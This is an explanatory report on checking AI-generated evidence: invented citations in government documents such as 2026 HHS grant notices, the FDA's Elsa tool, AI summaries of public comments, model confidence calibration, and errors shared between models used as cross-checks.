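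Google's NeuralGCM combines a physical model with machine learning. In results published in 2024, it tracked several decades of past climate accurately when given sea surface temperatures. Its developers also reported that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Newer models may do better, but accurate results for past climate would not be enough to show that.

Physics-based simulations can provide the warm climates missing from the observational record. Many AI climate models are emulators, trained on the output of a physics model to produce similar results much faster. A developer can train an emulator on simulations with low and high emissions and test it on an intermediate case. Holding out the high-emission case is a harder test because the emulator then has to predict warming beyond the range of its training data.

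An emulator that passes closely reproduces its parent model's results, including the errors. If the parent responds too strongly to carbon dioxide, a perfect emulator will too. Suppose an emulator matches its parent's global temperature in 2080 to within 0.1 °C. For an intermediate emissions pathway, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a very likely range in 2021 of 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by the last two decades of the century. The emulator's small error does not indicate where in that range the real climate will fall.

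A stricter test treats each physics model's simulation as if it were the real climate. The developer trains the AI only on the simulation up to 2025, then compares the AI's projection for 2080 with the simulated 2080. Repeating this with many physics models can expose a method that fails to extrapolate. A method that passes may still fail on the real climate, because physics models share code and assumptions, and the real climate may respond in a way that none of them includes.

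Energy and water must be conserved in any climate. The energy a simulated planet gains over time must equal what enters minus what leaves, and water that evaporates must stay in the air or return to the surface. If an AI model breaks these rules when simulating a warmer world, it has a fault that a checker can find today. A model that obeys them could still get clouds wrong, and clouds are a major reason why physics-based models disagree about future warming.

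Even in 2080, checking the projection against measured temperatures won't be straightforward. A climate projection describes the warming that would follow from a particular path of emissions. If countries cut emissions faster than that path assumed, temperatures below the projection won't show that the model was wrong. Checkers would first have to rerun the model with the actual emissions.

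## Checking evidence in regulatory documents

Regulators also cite published studies, which are easier to check than climate projections. The most obvious problem is a citation to an article that a language model has invented. A real study may also have found something different from what the document claims, or it may be the one favourable result among many unfavourable ones.

### Four questions about a citation

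A checker can ask four questions about a cited claim, each usually more expensive to answer than the one before:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the source named, with the same authors, title, journal and year?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is it representative of the evidence?

For journal articles, a database lookup can usually answer the first two. Most articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that publishers register along with the title and authors. Software can look up the code, but it must also compare the record with the citation, because a real DOI may belong to a different article. Lookups work less well for pamphlets, old government reports and other unregistered documents, which may exist even if a search finds nothing.

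To check whether a source supports a claim, someone has to read the source and compare the claim with whom the researchers studied, what they measured and what they found. A careful non-specialist can notice that a study of adults provides little evidence about teenagers, but it usually takes an expert to judge whether a study's design justifies a claim about cause and effect.

To find out whether a source is representative, a reviewer has to search for studies that the document left out. Suppose researchers run 20 trials of a useless program, and each trial has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If an agency cited only a trial that showed a benefit, the citation would pass the first three checks. In 2009, Steven Greenberg found a similar imbalance when he traced how researchers cited the evidence for one theory about the cause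 of a muscle disease. Four studies that supported the theory received 94% of the citations, and six that weakened it received the rest.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a checker can stop if the source doesn't exist. If the journal name is wrong, the checker may still be able to find the article the writer had in mind, and then has to ask whether it supports the claim.

### Seven citations for "body literacy"

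The grant notices that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in June 2026 cited seven articles in total. The quality of this evidence mattered legally because Congress had reserved about three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and HHS now required every program to teach body literacy.

Two counties and two nonprofit organisations sued. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains a sworn statement from one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, about how a legal assistant traced the articles. The assistant first pasted each author, title and journal into Google and found exact matches for only two. For the other five, the assistant searched the journal issue or website that HHS had cited, then looked for the article in the authors' publication lists or in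 research databases.

| First author cited | Found as cited? | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | No | None |
| Klaus | No | None |
| Polis | No | Similar title in another journal |
| Manhart | No | Similar title in another journal, about adults |
| Sinai | No | Similar title in another journal, about family planning methods |
| O'Donnell | Yes | Exact match |
| Hebert-Beirne | Yes | Exact match |

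The evidence that the Hall article doesn't exist is very strong. HHS placed it on pages 1–8 of the March 2012 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*, but the print articles in that issue start at page 388. Hall's CV doesn't list the article either. The evidence that the Klaus work doesn't exist is weaker. HHS credited it to a small institute in 2004, and the assistant searched the institute's online library and the PubMed listing of a doctor with the same name as Klaus. A publication that old could have been removed from the institute's website, and PubMed mainly covers journal articles.

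The Manhart citation shows why a checker shouldn't stop after correcting a journal's name. The first eight words of the cited title match a real article by Manhart exactly, but the real title continues "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds" where HHS had "Adolescents". HHS used the citation to support a statement about adolescent sexual decision-making, but the real study was of adults. Correcting only the journal would have made the citation look more trustworthy while leaving the claim unsupported.

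HHS cited Sinai for the claim that girls who receive body literacy education are more likely to remain abstinent. The closest real article to that citation reviews how well fertility-awareness methods prevent pregnancy. Hennepin County argues that the real Polis article doesn't support HHS either, but doesn't explain why.

The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two citations, so the case doesn't show whether those articles support the notices. One, by Hebert-Beirne and colleagues, concerns the effect of a pelvic health curriculum on girls' knowledge. Even a sound study of knowledge wouldn't show that the lessons reduce pregnancies, which is what Congress was paying for.

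HHS already had a way to check whether favourable studies were representative. Its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Evidence Review, a process similar to peer review, examined studies of prevention programs and identified which programs had rigorous evidence behind them. The 2023 notice directed applicants to this review. The 2026 notice didn't mention it, and seven citations would have been a poor replacement even if they had contained no errors.

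Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the law demanded evidence and HHS had none. This fits how language models fail. A model asked for studies supporting a well-researched claim may cite real ones, but if no supporting studies exist, it can only supply citations by inventing them or misusing real studies. The pattern doesn't show that anyone at HHS knew the citations were false.

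### The government's answer and the ruling

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the faulty citations a "hallmark" of AI, almost the same words the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had used about an earlier HHS report, according to PolitiFact. The court did not find that HHS had used AI, and it didn't need to, because a citation that fails to support a policy is useless whether a person or a language model wrote it.

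In HHS's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the government did not defend the disputed citations when it argued the merits. It argued that the notices only invited applications and were not final decisions, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices. It also wrote that it could not fully discuss the merits at such short notice, and that a complete review would show that HHS had "considered the available evidence".

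At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all of a program had to address abstinence or body literacy. The court rejected this because the notices contained no such exception, and a court can judge only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. The same rule would make it hard for an agency to defend a decision with better studies found after someone has sued, so agencies should check citations before publication.

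On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the new policy until a final ruling. The judge did not restore the grants that HHS had already cancelled, because it was unclear whether the court had the power to do so. Besides the problems with the citations, the court found that HHS had probably used vague terms, ignored evidence against abstinence-only teaching and failed to explain why it had changed course, so HHS might well have lost even if all seven citations had been sound.

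According to Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, the plaintiffs then filed a motion on 2 September to hold the program's funds. Later that month, NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that most of the money was still unspent with days left in the fiscal year. On 22 October, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* that Hennepin County's lawyers were accusing the government of illegally giving funds to a contractor, with unusual haste and out of public view.

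### Invented citations in other government documents

The earlier HHS report was the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, which the White House published in May 2025. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven studies cited in the report did not exist. PolitiFact notes that the false citations had the correct format, named reputable journals and included realistic DOIs. A checker would have found the problem in seconds by entering the DOIs into the registry, but not by only confirming that the citations had them. The White House blamed formatting errors, and the government replaced the report online.

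A web search can also make a fabricated citation look real. In 2025, the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a long-term education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least 15 citations to nonexistent sources. One was to a film that was never made. The same citation appeared in a university's style guide as an invented example of how to cite a film, so searching for the exact title would have produced a match, but only in that guide.

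In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a 2025 government report after Christopher Rudge, a university researcher, noticed that it cited nonexistent work. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed. That is only partly reassuring, because someone should have reconsidered any recommendation that relied on the nonexistent work, and if none did, the references misled readers about the evidence behind the recommendations.

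Journalists, academics and opposing lawyers found these cases, usually in documents that had already attracted attention. The cases therefore prove that the problem exists in several countries, but not how common it is. To estimate that, an auditor would have to check the citations in a random sample of government documents.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

Invented studies could do more harm in a drug review than in a report on general policy. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced Elsa, a language model that helps its staff read, write and summarise documents. The next month, CNN reported that current and former FDA employees had seen it invent studies or misrepresent real research. One employee said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. Staff also said that Elsa gave wrong answers to simple factual questions, such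 as how many drugs of a certain type the agency had approved for children.

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, replied that using Elsa was optional. Employees who distrust Elsa can therefore avoid it, but this doesn't protect the public if other employees trust it too much. The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could invent information, like other language models, and said its answers were safer when it drew on a library of documents.

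Requiring Elsa to link each answer to a passage in its document library is a reasonable defence against invented sources, because a reviewer can open the document and see whether the passage is there. The reviewer still has to decide whether the passage supports the answer. The reviewer also can't tell from the library alone which documents are missing. If it contains a company's three successful trials but not its two failed ones, Elsa could summarise every document correctly and still give a misleading picture of the drug.

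The FDA's 2026 version of Elsa has direct access to agency data. This could help it answer questions about numbers of drugs, which the 2025 version had to answer without the relevant records. But it also allows errors that are harder to see. Suppose a reviewer asks how many patients had liver damage after taking a drug, and the software counts reports instead of patients. If some patients have two reports, the count will be too high even though every record is real. The reviewer has to check the query as well as the answer to catch the error.

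The staff accounts don't give an error rate for Elsa because nobody counted how often it was right, and the FDA's launch announcement didn't give one either. The agency could estimate the rate by asking Elsa a random sample of questions from past reviews that experts have already answered. If Elsa answered 285 of 300 correctly, its estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The FDA should report results separately for summaries, counts and literature searches, because a low overall error rate could hide a high rate of invented studies.

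### Automated citation checks

Software can check references much faster than a legal assistant can. A typical program extracts the author, title, journal and year from each reference, searches one or more databases, and flags references without a close match. The developer has to decide how close the match must be. A lenient program would probably accept the Manhart citation, because eight of the nine words in the cited title appear in the same order in the real one. A strict program would flag it, but also flag real references with a misspelt word or a missing subtitle.

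As with damage maps, precision falls when the real cases are rare. Suppose a program catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. Here is how it would do on 10,000 references:

| | 2% invented | 21% invented |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references flagged | 190 | 1,995 |
| Real references flagged | 490 | 395 |
| Precision | 28% | 83% |
| Invented references missed | 10 | 105 |

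At the lower rate, most flags are false. The program is still useful because staff have to look up only 680 references instead of 10,000. But an agency that automatically deleted every flagged reference would remove more real evidence than false evidence.

The higher rate is plausible. In July 2026, a Google audit of AI-written papers found that phantom references, meaning references to works that don't exist, reached 21% in the systems used for comparison. Rates vary widely between systems and have changed over time. In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in short papers written by two versions of ChatGPT. Of the references from GPT-3.5, 55% were invented, compared with 18% from the newer GPT-4. Of the references to real works, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 contained substantial errors, such as a wrong year or page number.

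Invented references can also get past expert readers. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 of them in some 50 papers that the NeurIPS conference had accepted the previous year. Those papers were roughly 1% of all it scanned, and several reviewers had read each one. Reviewers generally concentrate on a paper's argument and seldom look up every reference, so an agency can't assume they have checked that every source exists.

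An audit that only counts references that don't exist does not check whether the real ones support the text. A language model with a search tool may cite only real web pages and still misreport what they contain. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested this with medical questions, using a second language model to judge whether each source supported the statement that cited it. About 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support from the cited source, even when the model could search the web.

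The automated judge agreed with a consensus of doctors 88% of the time. Suppose that rate holds for both supported and unsupported statements, and an agency uses the judge on 1,000 statements, 300 of which are unsupported. The judge would catch 264 of the unsupported statements and miss 36, and it would wrongly flag 84 of the 700 supported ones. That is accurate enough to choose which statements people should read first, but not to approve a document. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text.

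People misuse sources too. In a 2025 review of studies, Baethge and Jergas estimated that about 17% of the statements that medical papers attribute to other papers are inaccurate, and that about half of these errors are serious. An agency that wants to know whether AI has made its documents worse should therefore run the same check on documents from before it adopted AI. Assuming that those documents had no citation errors would exaggerate the harm.

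Agencies can make the reading easier by requiring drafters to quote the passage that supports each claim and give its page number. Software can then confirm that the passage appears in the source, and an expert can judge a paragraph instead of searching a 40-page article. This would probably have exposed all five faulty citations in the HHS notices. Nobody can copy a passage from an article that doesn't exist, and anyone looking for one in the Manhart article would have seen that it was about adults. Experts still need access to the full source, because a passage can mislead if a qualification appears on the next page.

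None of these audits can detect evidence that a document omits. A language model could search for missing studies, but a checker would then need to know how many the model had failed to find. One test is to give the model a question that a thorough expert review has already covered and count how many of the review's studies it finds. The review must be too recent to have been in the model's training data, and the model must not be able to find the review online.

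### AI summaries of public comments

Before making rules, governments often ask the public for comments, which become part of the evidence they must consider. The UK government's AI incubator built Consult, a tool that uses a language model to sort these comments. The model proposes a list of themes, such as "practitioners need more training". Officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each comment to one or more themes.

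Consult's first live use was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received more than 2,000 replies. Officials also reviewed every reply. The incubator's 2025 evaluation compared the model's theme assignments with the officials' and reported an F1 score of about 0.76. It also found that the disagreements made almost no difference to which themes were most common.

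That result is encouraging if officials mainly want to know which concerns came up most often. But whether 0.76 is a good score depends on how well people agree with each other, because two officials may choose different themes for the same reply. If two officials working separately also score about 0.76 against each other, the model is doing about as well as a colleague, but if they score 0.95, it is doing much worse. The comparison also has to be blind, because someone who sees the model's answer first may accept a doubtful label they wouldn't have chosen, which would raise the score.

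An overall score can hide the fact that a model missed a rare theme entirely. Suppose officials assign 4,000 labels to 2,000 replies, and the model also assigns 4,000, of which 3,040 match. Precision and recall are both 76%, so F1 is 0.76. Suppose also that 40 replies warned about a dangerous drug interaction and the model missed the theme in all of them. If the model had added those 40 labels, F1 would have risen only to 0.77. Reporting recall separately for each theme would reveal the gap, as long as the theme was on the list. If the model never proposed the theme and officials didn't add it, neither would assign it, and the omission would not lower the score.

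Checking every reply is difficult in larger consultations. Later in 2025, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. They had less than two seconds per reply, so they can't have read them all. Checking a random sample would let officials correct the totals for each theme, but the sample could easily miss an unusual reply that the model had misunderstood.

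Unusual comments can matter more than common ones. In the United States, agencies must respond to significant comments, and courts can overturn a rule if an agency ignores one. An engineer who shows that an agency has miscalculated the cost of a rule may deserve more attention than 5,000 people who send the same letter. Labeling the engineer's comment "cost" would count as correct even if the summary never mentioned the mistake.

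Agencies could test whether a model's summaries of public comments leave out crucial ones. Courts have overturned rules because agencies failed to answer particular comments, so the comments that mattered are already known. An agency could give the model all the comments on each of those rules and check whether its summary includes the crucial one. If the model succeeded in all 60 attempts, the rule of three would imply that it probably misses no more than 5% of such comments. The test would be less convincing if the model's training data included accounts of the court cases.

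Agreement with officials also doesn't show who wrote the comments. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal US internet rules were fake. Many used real people's names without their consent. A person and a language model could sort all of those comments into the right themes and agree perfectly without detecting the fakes. To estimate how many were genuine, someone would have to ask a random sample of the supposed authors whether they had sent them.

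## What a model's confidence and a second model's agreement are worth

Reading a cited study or public comment to check a language model's claim takes a person's time. Three other checks take almost none: asking the model how likely it is to be right, asking it the same question several times, and asking another model. But these checks rely on language models' answers rather than on the source or the disaster site, so each misses some errors.

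| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A claim and a request for a probability | A number, such as 90% | Errors that get the same high rating as correct answers |
| Repeated sampling | One question, asked perhaps 15 times | The share of answers that match | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Second model | The claim, or the question behind it | Agreement or disagreement | Errors both models make |

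### Asking for a probability

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that language models on average stated more confidence than their accuracy justified across a range of tasks. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their confidence ratings are therefore least reliable on difficult claims, which are the ones a checker most needs to be warned about.

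A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give better probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading language models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores, where lower is better, than a random guesser who states the true odds. This can happen even to a fairly accurate model. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.30, while someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.19.

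A model's stated confidence can far exceed its success rate on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its stated chances averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score, a measure of forecast error where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and stating 61.7% every time about 0.357, so the differences between its probabilities carried almost no information.

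Letting the model choose the conjectures probably widened the gap. If its estimates are too high for some problems and too low for others, it will tend to pick those it has overrated. But an agency that publishes only the claims a model rates as likely would select in the same way.

Staff who have already checked many similar claims can correct a model's confidence ratings. If 70% of the claims the model rated at 90% turned out to be true, they can treat a 90% rating as 70%. This improves calibration but doesn't make the ratings better at separating true claims from false ones. Conformal methods can add a guarantee about the error rate. E-scores, which Dhillon, Pandeva and Curth describe in *ERCIM News*, keep such a guarantee valid even if users choose their tolerance for error after seeing the answers.

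### Confidence in climate statements

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many of its findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the labels from 300 IPCC sentences and asked language models to guess them.

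| | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three people with no climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without web search | 48.7% |
| A much smaller model trained on other IPCC sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Most models gave the statements higher confidence ratings than the experts had. On the four-step scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were higher by an average of 0.07 of a step, and GPT-4o's by 0.28. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, its ratings became more overconfident. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

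The score with web search is weak evidence of good judgement, because the IPCC prints each confidence label at the end of the sentence and the model could have found it by searching. The result still suggests that policy staff who want to know how confident climate scientists are in a finding should look up the IPCC sentence instead of asking a model to estimate.

This test also concerns the experts' confidence in a statement, not the model's confidence in its own answers. A model could do well on it and still be overconfident about a figure it made up.

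### Asking the same question several times

Repeated sampling uses the randomness in how language models generate text. Software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "420 ppm" and "about 420 parts per million" count as one answer. It then measures how widely the answers spread, often with this formula:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If all 15 answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split 12, 2 and 1, it is 0.63, and if they split evenly among three groups, it is 1.10. A high value is a warning sign. For example, a model that invents a reference may well give a different journal or year each time it is asked, which sampling would reveal.

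Sampling can't expose an error that the model repeats. If many web pages copied an outdated emission figure, a model trained on them might give that figure every time. By the rule of three, 15 matching answers show that the model would probably answer differently less than about 20% of the time, but they don't show that the answer is true.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all match the model's original wrong answer. They tested four small and medium-sized language models on science and trivia questions. They scored each check by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The entropy check scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples but 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is mostly worse than guessing.

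That failure follows largely from the definition, since an answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy. Some correct answers vary, so a repeated error can look more trustworthy than a correct answer. Asking a model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, which is a more informative result. This method scored 0.53–0.75 on those errors and 0.67–0.85 on the others.

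Repeated sampling misses a larger share of errors as models grow. Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between samples became much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 20 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 5 and 10. The larger model makes half as many errors, but sampling would miss two-thirds of them instead of one-third.

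A long answer can also mix sound and unsound statements, so one confidence rating for the whole text is not very useful. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) splits each response into individual claims. It combines repeated sampling with the model's assessment of its own claims, and corrects the ratings against known answers. This improved calibration on factual questions but exposed failures on questions with a false premise. If an official asks why an agency withdrew a rule that is still in force, a model may accept the premise and give the same plausible reason each time.

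### Declining to answer

A system that rates its own answers can also withhold the doubtful ones, which researchers call abstention. How much this helps depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system withholds the 200 with the lowest ratings. If those include 90 of the wrong answers, the error rate among the remaining 800 falls from 15% to 7.5%. If the ratings were uninformative, the 200 would include about 30 wrong answers and the error rate would stay at about 15%.

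Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system that bases abstention on evidence instead of the model's stated confidence:

1. A language model splits a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones.
2. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence.
3. For each critical condition, software subtracts the strongest contradiction score from the strongest support score.
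4. The largest of these gaps, whether positive or negative, becomes the confidence in the answer. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the system abstains.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with answers of yes, no or maybe. Withholding the least confident 20% of answers raised the error rate for all six. With GPT-4o mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. Errors became less common only when the system withheld many more answers. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that withholding answers matters more for reliability than the choice of language model.

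The results look better on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence, where withholding a fifth of the answers reduced the error rate from about 60% to 51%. But a version of the system that always gave the noncommittal answer scored 100%, and one that had to give a definite verdict scored 0%. This implies that the correct label for every claim tested was "not enough information". The test could therefore show whether the system avoided unjustified verdicts, but not whether it recognised good evidence.

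The fourth step may be part of the problem because it uses the largest gap. A claim might say that a program reduced pregnancies among teenagers. If the evidence clearly states that the participants were teenagers but never mentions pregnancies, the evidence about age alone gives the system high confidence. Using the smallest gap would make the rating depend on the weakest part of the evidence.

### The arithmetic of agreement

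When two models judge a yes-or-no claim and both are wrong, they always agree. If each model has an error rate of e, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of claims both get wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. With a correlation of 1, the models make exactly the same mistakes. Here are the results for two models that are each wrong 10% of the time:

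| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.5 between two models' errors makes their agreed answers five times as likely to be wrong, but it also halves the number of disagreements. Someone who sees only their agreement rate might therefore trust these models more than a pair whose errors are independent.

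Suppose an agency checks 1,000 claims this way, the first model gets 100 of them wrong, and a person correctly settles every disagreement. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, the person will find 90 of the 100 errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person will find only 45, and the other 55 will be accepted because the models agree.

Adding more models doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose 5% of claims mislead every model, perhaps because they all learned from the same mistaken source, and independent errors bring each model's error rate to 10%. When two models agree, they are wrong 5.8% of the time. When ten models all agree, they are wrong 8.3% of the time. The error rate rises because requiring unanimity discards many claims that most models judged correctly but keeps every claim that misleads them all.

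### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which covered 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

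Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using a second model from another developer therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first's. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would choose it more often than chance predicts. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will also appear to share an error when both give the correct answer. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, though probably not a pair of models that match almost perfectly.

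Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the grader gives the same wrong answer to 90 of them and so marks those 90 as correct. If the grader also wrongly rejects 50 of the 700 correct answers, the measured accuracy is 74%, while the true accuracy is 70%. Kim and colleagues found that graders generally overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

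Tan and colleagues reported a much lower figure. Of the self-consistent errors made by one model, Qwen2.5-14B, another model, Llama3.1-70B, consistently repeated only 9.6%. This doesn't contradict the 60%, because the two percentages have different denominators. An invented set of 100 questions, all of which the first model consistently gets wrong, shows how both can hold:

| Second model's answer | Questions |
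|---|---|
| Right | 75 |
| Wrong, but different from the first model's | 10 |
| The same wrong answer, but not every time | 5 |
| The same wrong answer every time | 10 |

The second model is wrong on 25 of the 100 questions, and on 15 of those 25 (60%) it gives the same wrong answer as the first model. It consistently repeats the first model's error on 10 of the 100 questions (10%). Kim and colleagues counted only cases where both models were wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted cases where the second model was right or changed its answer.

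For a checker, the 85 questions on which the second model disagrees with the first are the most useful part of this example, because asking the first model again would expose none of those errors. But the 9.6% isn't evidence that the two real models err independently. The questions had open answers, so two unrelated models would rarely give the same wrong answer by chance.

An agency can measure how often its two models make the same error by checking a random sample of the claims on which they agree. Staff who check only the disagreements will miss these errors.

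### When a second model helps

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested language models as reviewers of 30 pieces of Korean-language code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated the pieces, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (57%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%).

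The mixed pair may have found more errors than two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model. On the 29 pieces that allowed a fair comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could easily be chance. The headline comparison uses Claude's first run, which found 56 errors, but its next two runs found only 37 and 29. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

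The two reviewers also missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had missed errors independently, both would have found about 24 of the same errors and about 54 would have escaped them both. They actually found 35 of the same errors and both missed 65, so even the best pair missed 43% of the planted errors.

Asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation produced the worst combination of precision and recall, so it is better to start a new session. The reviewers from other companies all did better than Claude on tutorials, but not on code. Tutorials are closer to policy documents than code is. These reviewers also wrongly reported that some features and tools did not exist. A second model could similarly reject a true statement about a regulation that appeared after its training ended.

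### Two methods for drug impurities

Drug regulators accept agreement between two models as sufficient for some safety decisions. Manufacturing leaves traces of other chemicals in medicines, and some of these impurities are mutagenic, meaning they can damage DNA and might cause cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which measures whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Since 2014, the M7 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) has let companies predict the Ames result from a chemical's structure when no test data exist.

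FDA's current guidance, *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), recommends that a company use two models to predict whether an impurity is mutagenic. Neither is a language model. One applies expert-written rules about which structures react with DNA, and the other finds statistical patterns in past test results. If neither raises an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without further testing. If there is a relevant alert, the company can keep the impurity below a safe limit or run the Ames test, and a negative result overrules the prediction.

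The rule also covers cases where a prediction model abstains because a chemical is outside its domain, meaning too unlike the chemicals the model was built on. According to FDA's accompanying questions and answers (2023), an abstention does not count as a negative prediction, and the company needs further evidence, such as test results for similar chemicals. The abstention is based on comparing the chemical with known ones, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its answer.

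Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, measured how well the pair works. They collected predictions for 15,886 chemicals that drug companies had put through the Ames test, most of which the models' developers had probably never seen. Both methods gave a clear answer for 10,083:

| Rule-based method | Statistical method | Chemicals | Mutagenic in the Ames test |
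|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |
| Positive | Negative | 499 | 37.5% |
| Negative | Positive | 353 | 24.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |

These figures imply that each method was wrong about 15–16% of the time and that both were wrong about 11.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong only 2.4% of the time. The correlation between the errors is about 0.68. When the methods agreed, they were wrong 12.5% of the time, only slightly less often than either method alone.

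For patients, the most important errors are mutagenic chemicals that both methods clear. Both methods cleared about 646, or 39% of the mutagenic chemicals in the table, while the rule-based method alone would have cleared 44%. A chemical cleared by the rule-based method had an 8.8% chance of being mutagenic, which fell to 8.1% if the statistical method also cleared it.

Two methods built on different principles can still share most of their errors. One likely reason is that both draw on much of the same public knowledge about mutagenic chemicals, which may not cover companies' unpublished chemicals. Errors in the reference data also contribute, because the Ames test doesn't always give the same result when a laboratory repeats it. If the recorded result is wrong, two correct predictions count as a shared error.

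The methods do better on the most dangerous chemicals. *Chemical rules for optimization of chemical mutagenicity via matched molecular pairs analysis* reports an average recall on strong mutagens of 69% for statistical tools and 75% for rule-based tools. The tools have also improved. Honma (2025), in *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, writes that recall for new chemicals was below 50% when M7 began and that average accuracy is now about 85%. Recall and accuracy are not directly comparable. In the collection that Amberg and colleagues studied, 17% of the chemicals were mutagenic, so a method that cleared every chemical would have been 83% accurate with a recall of zero.

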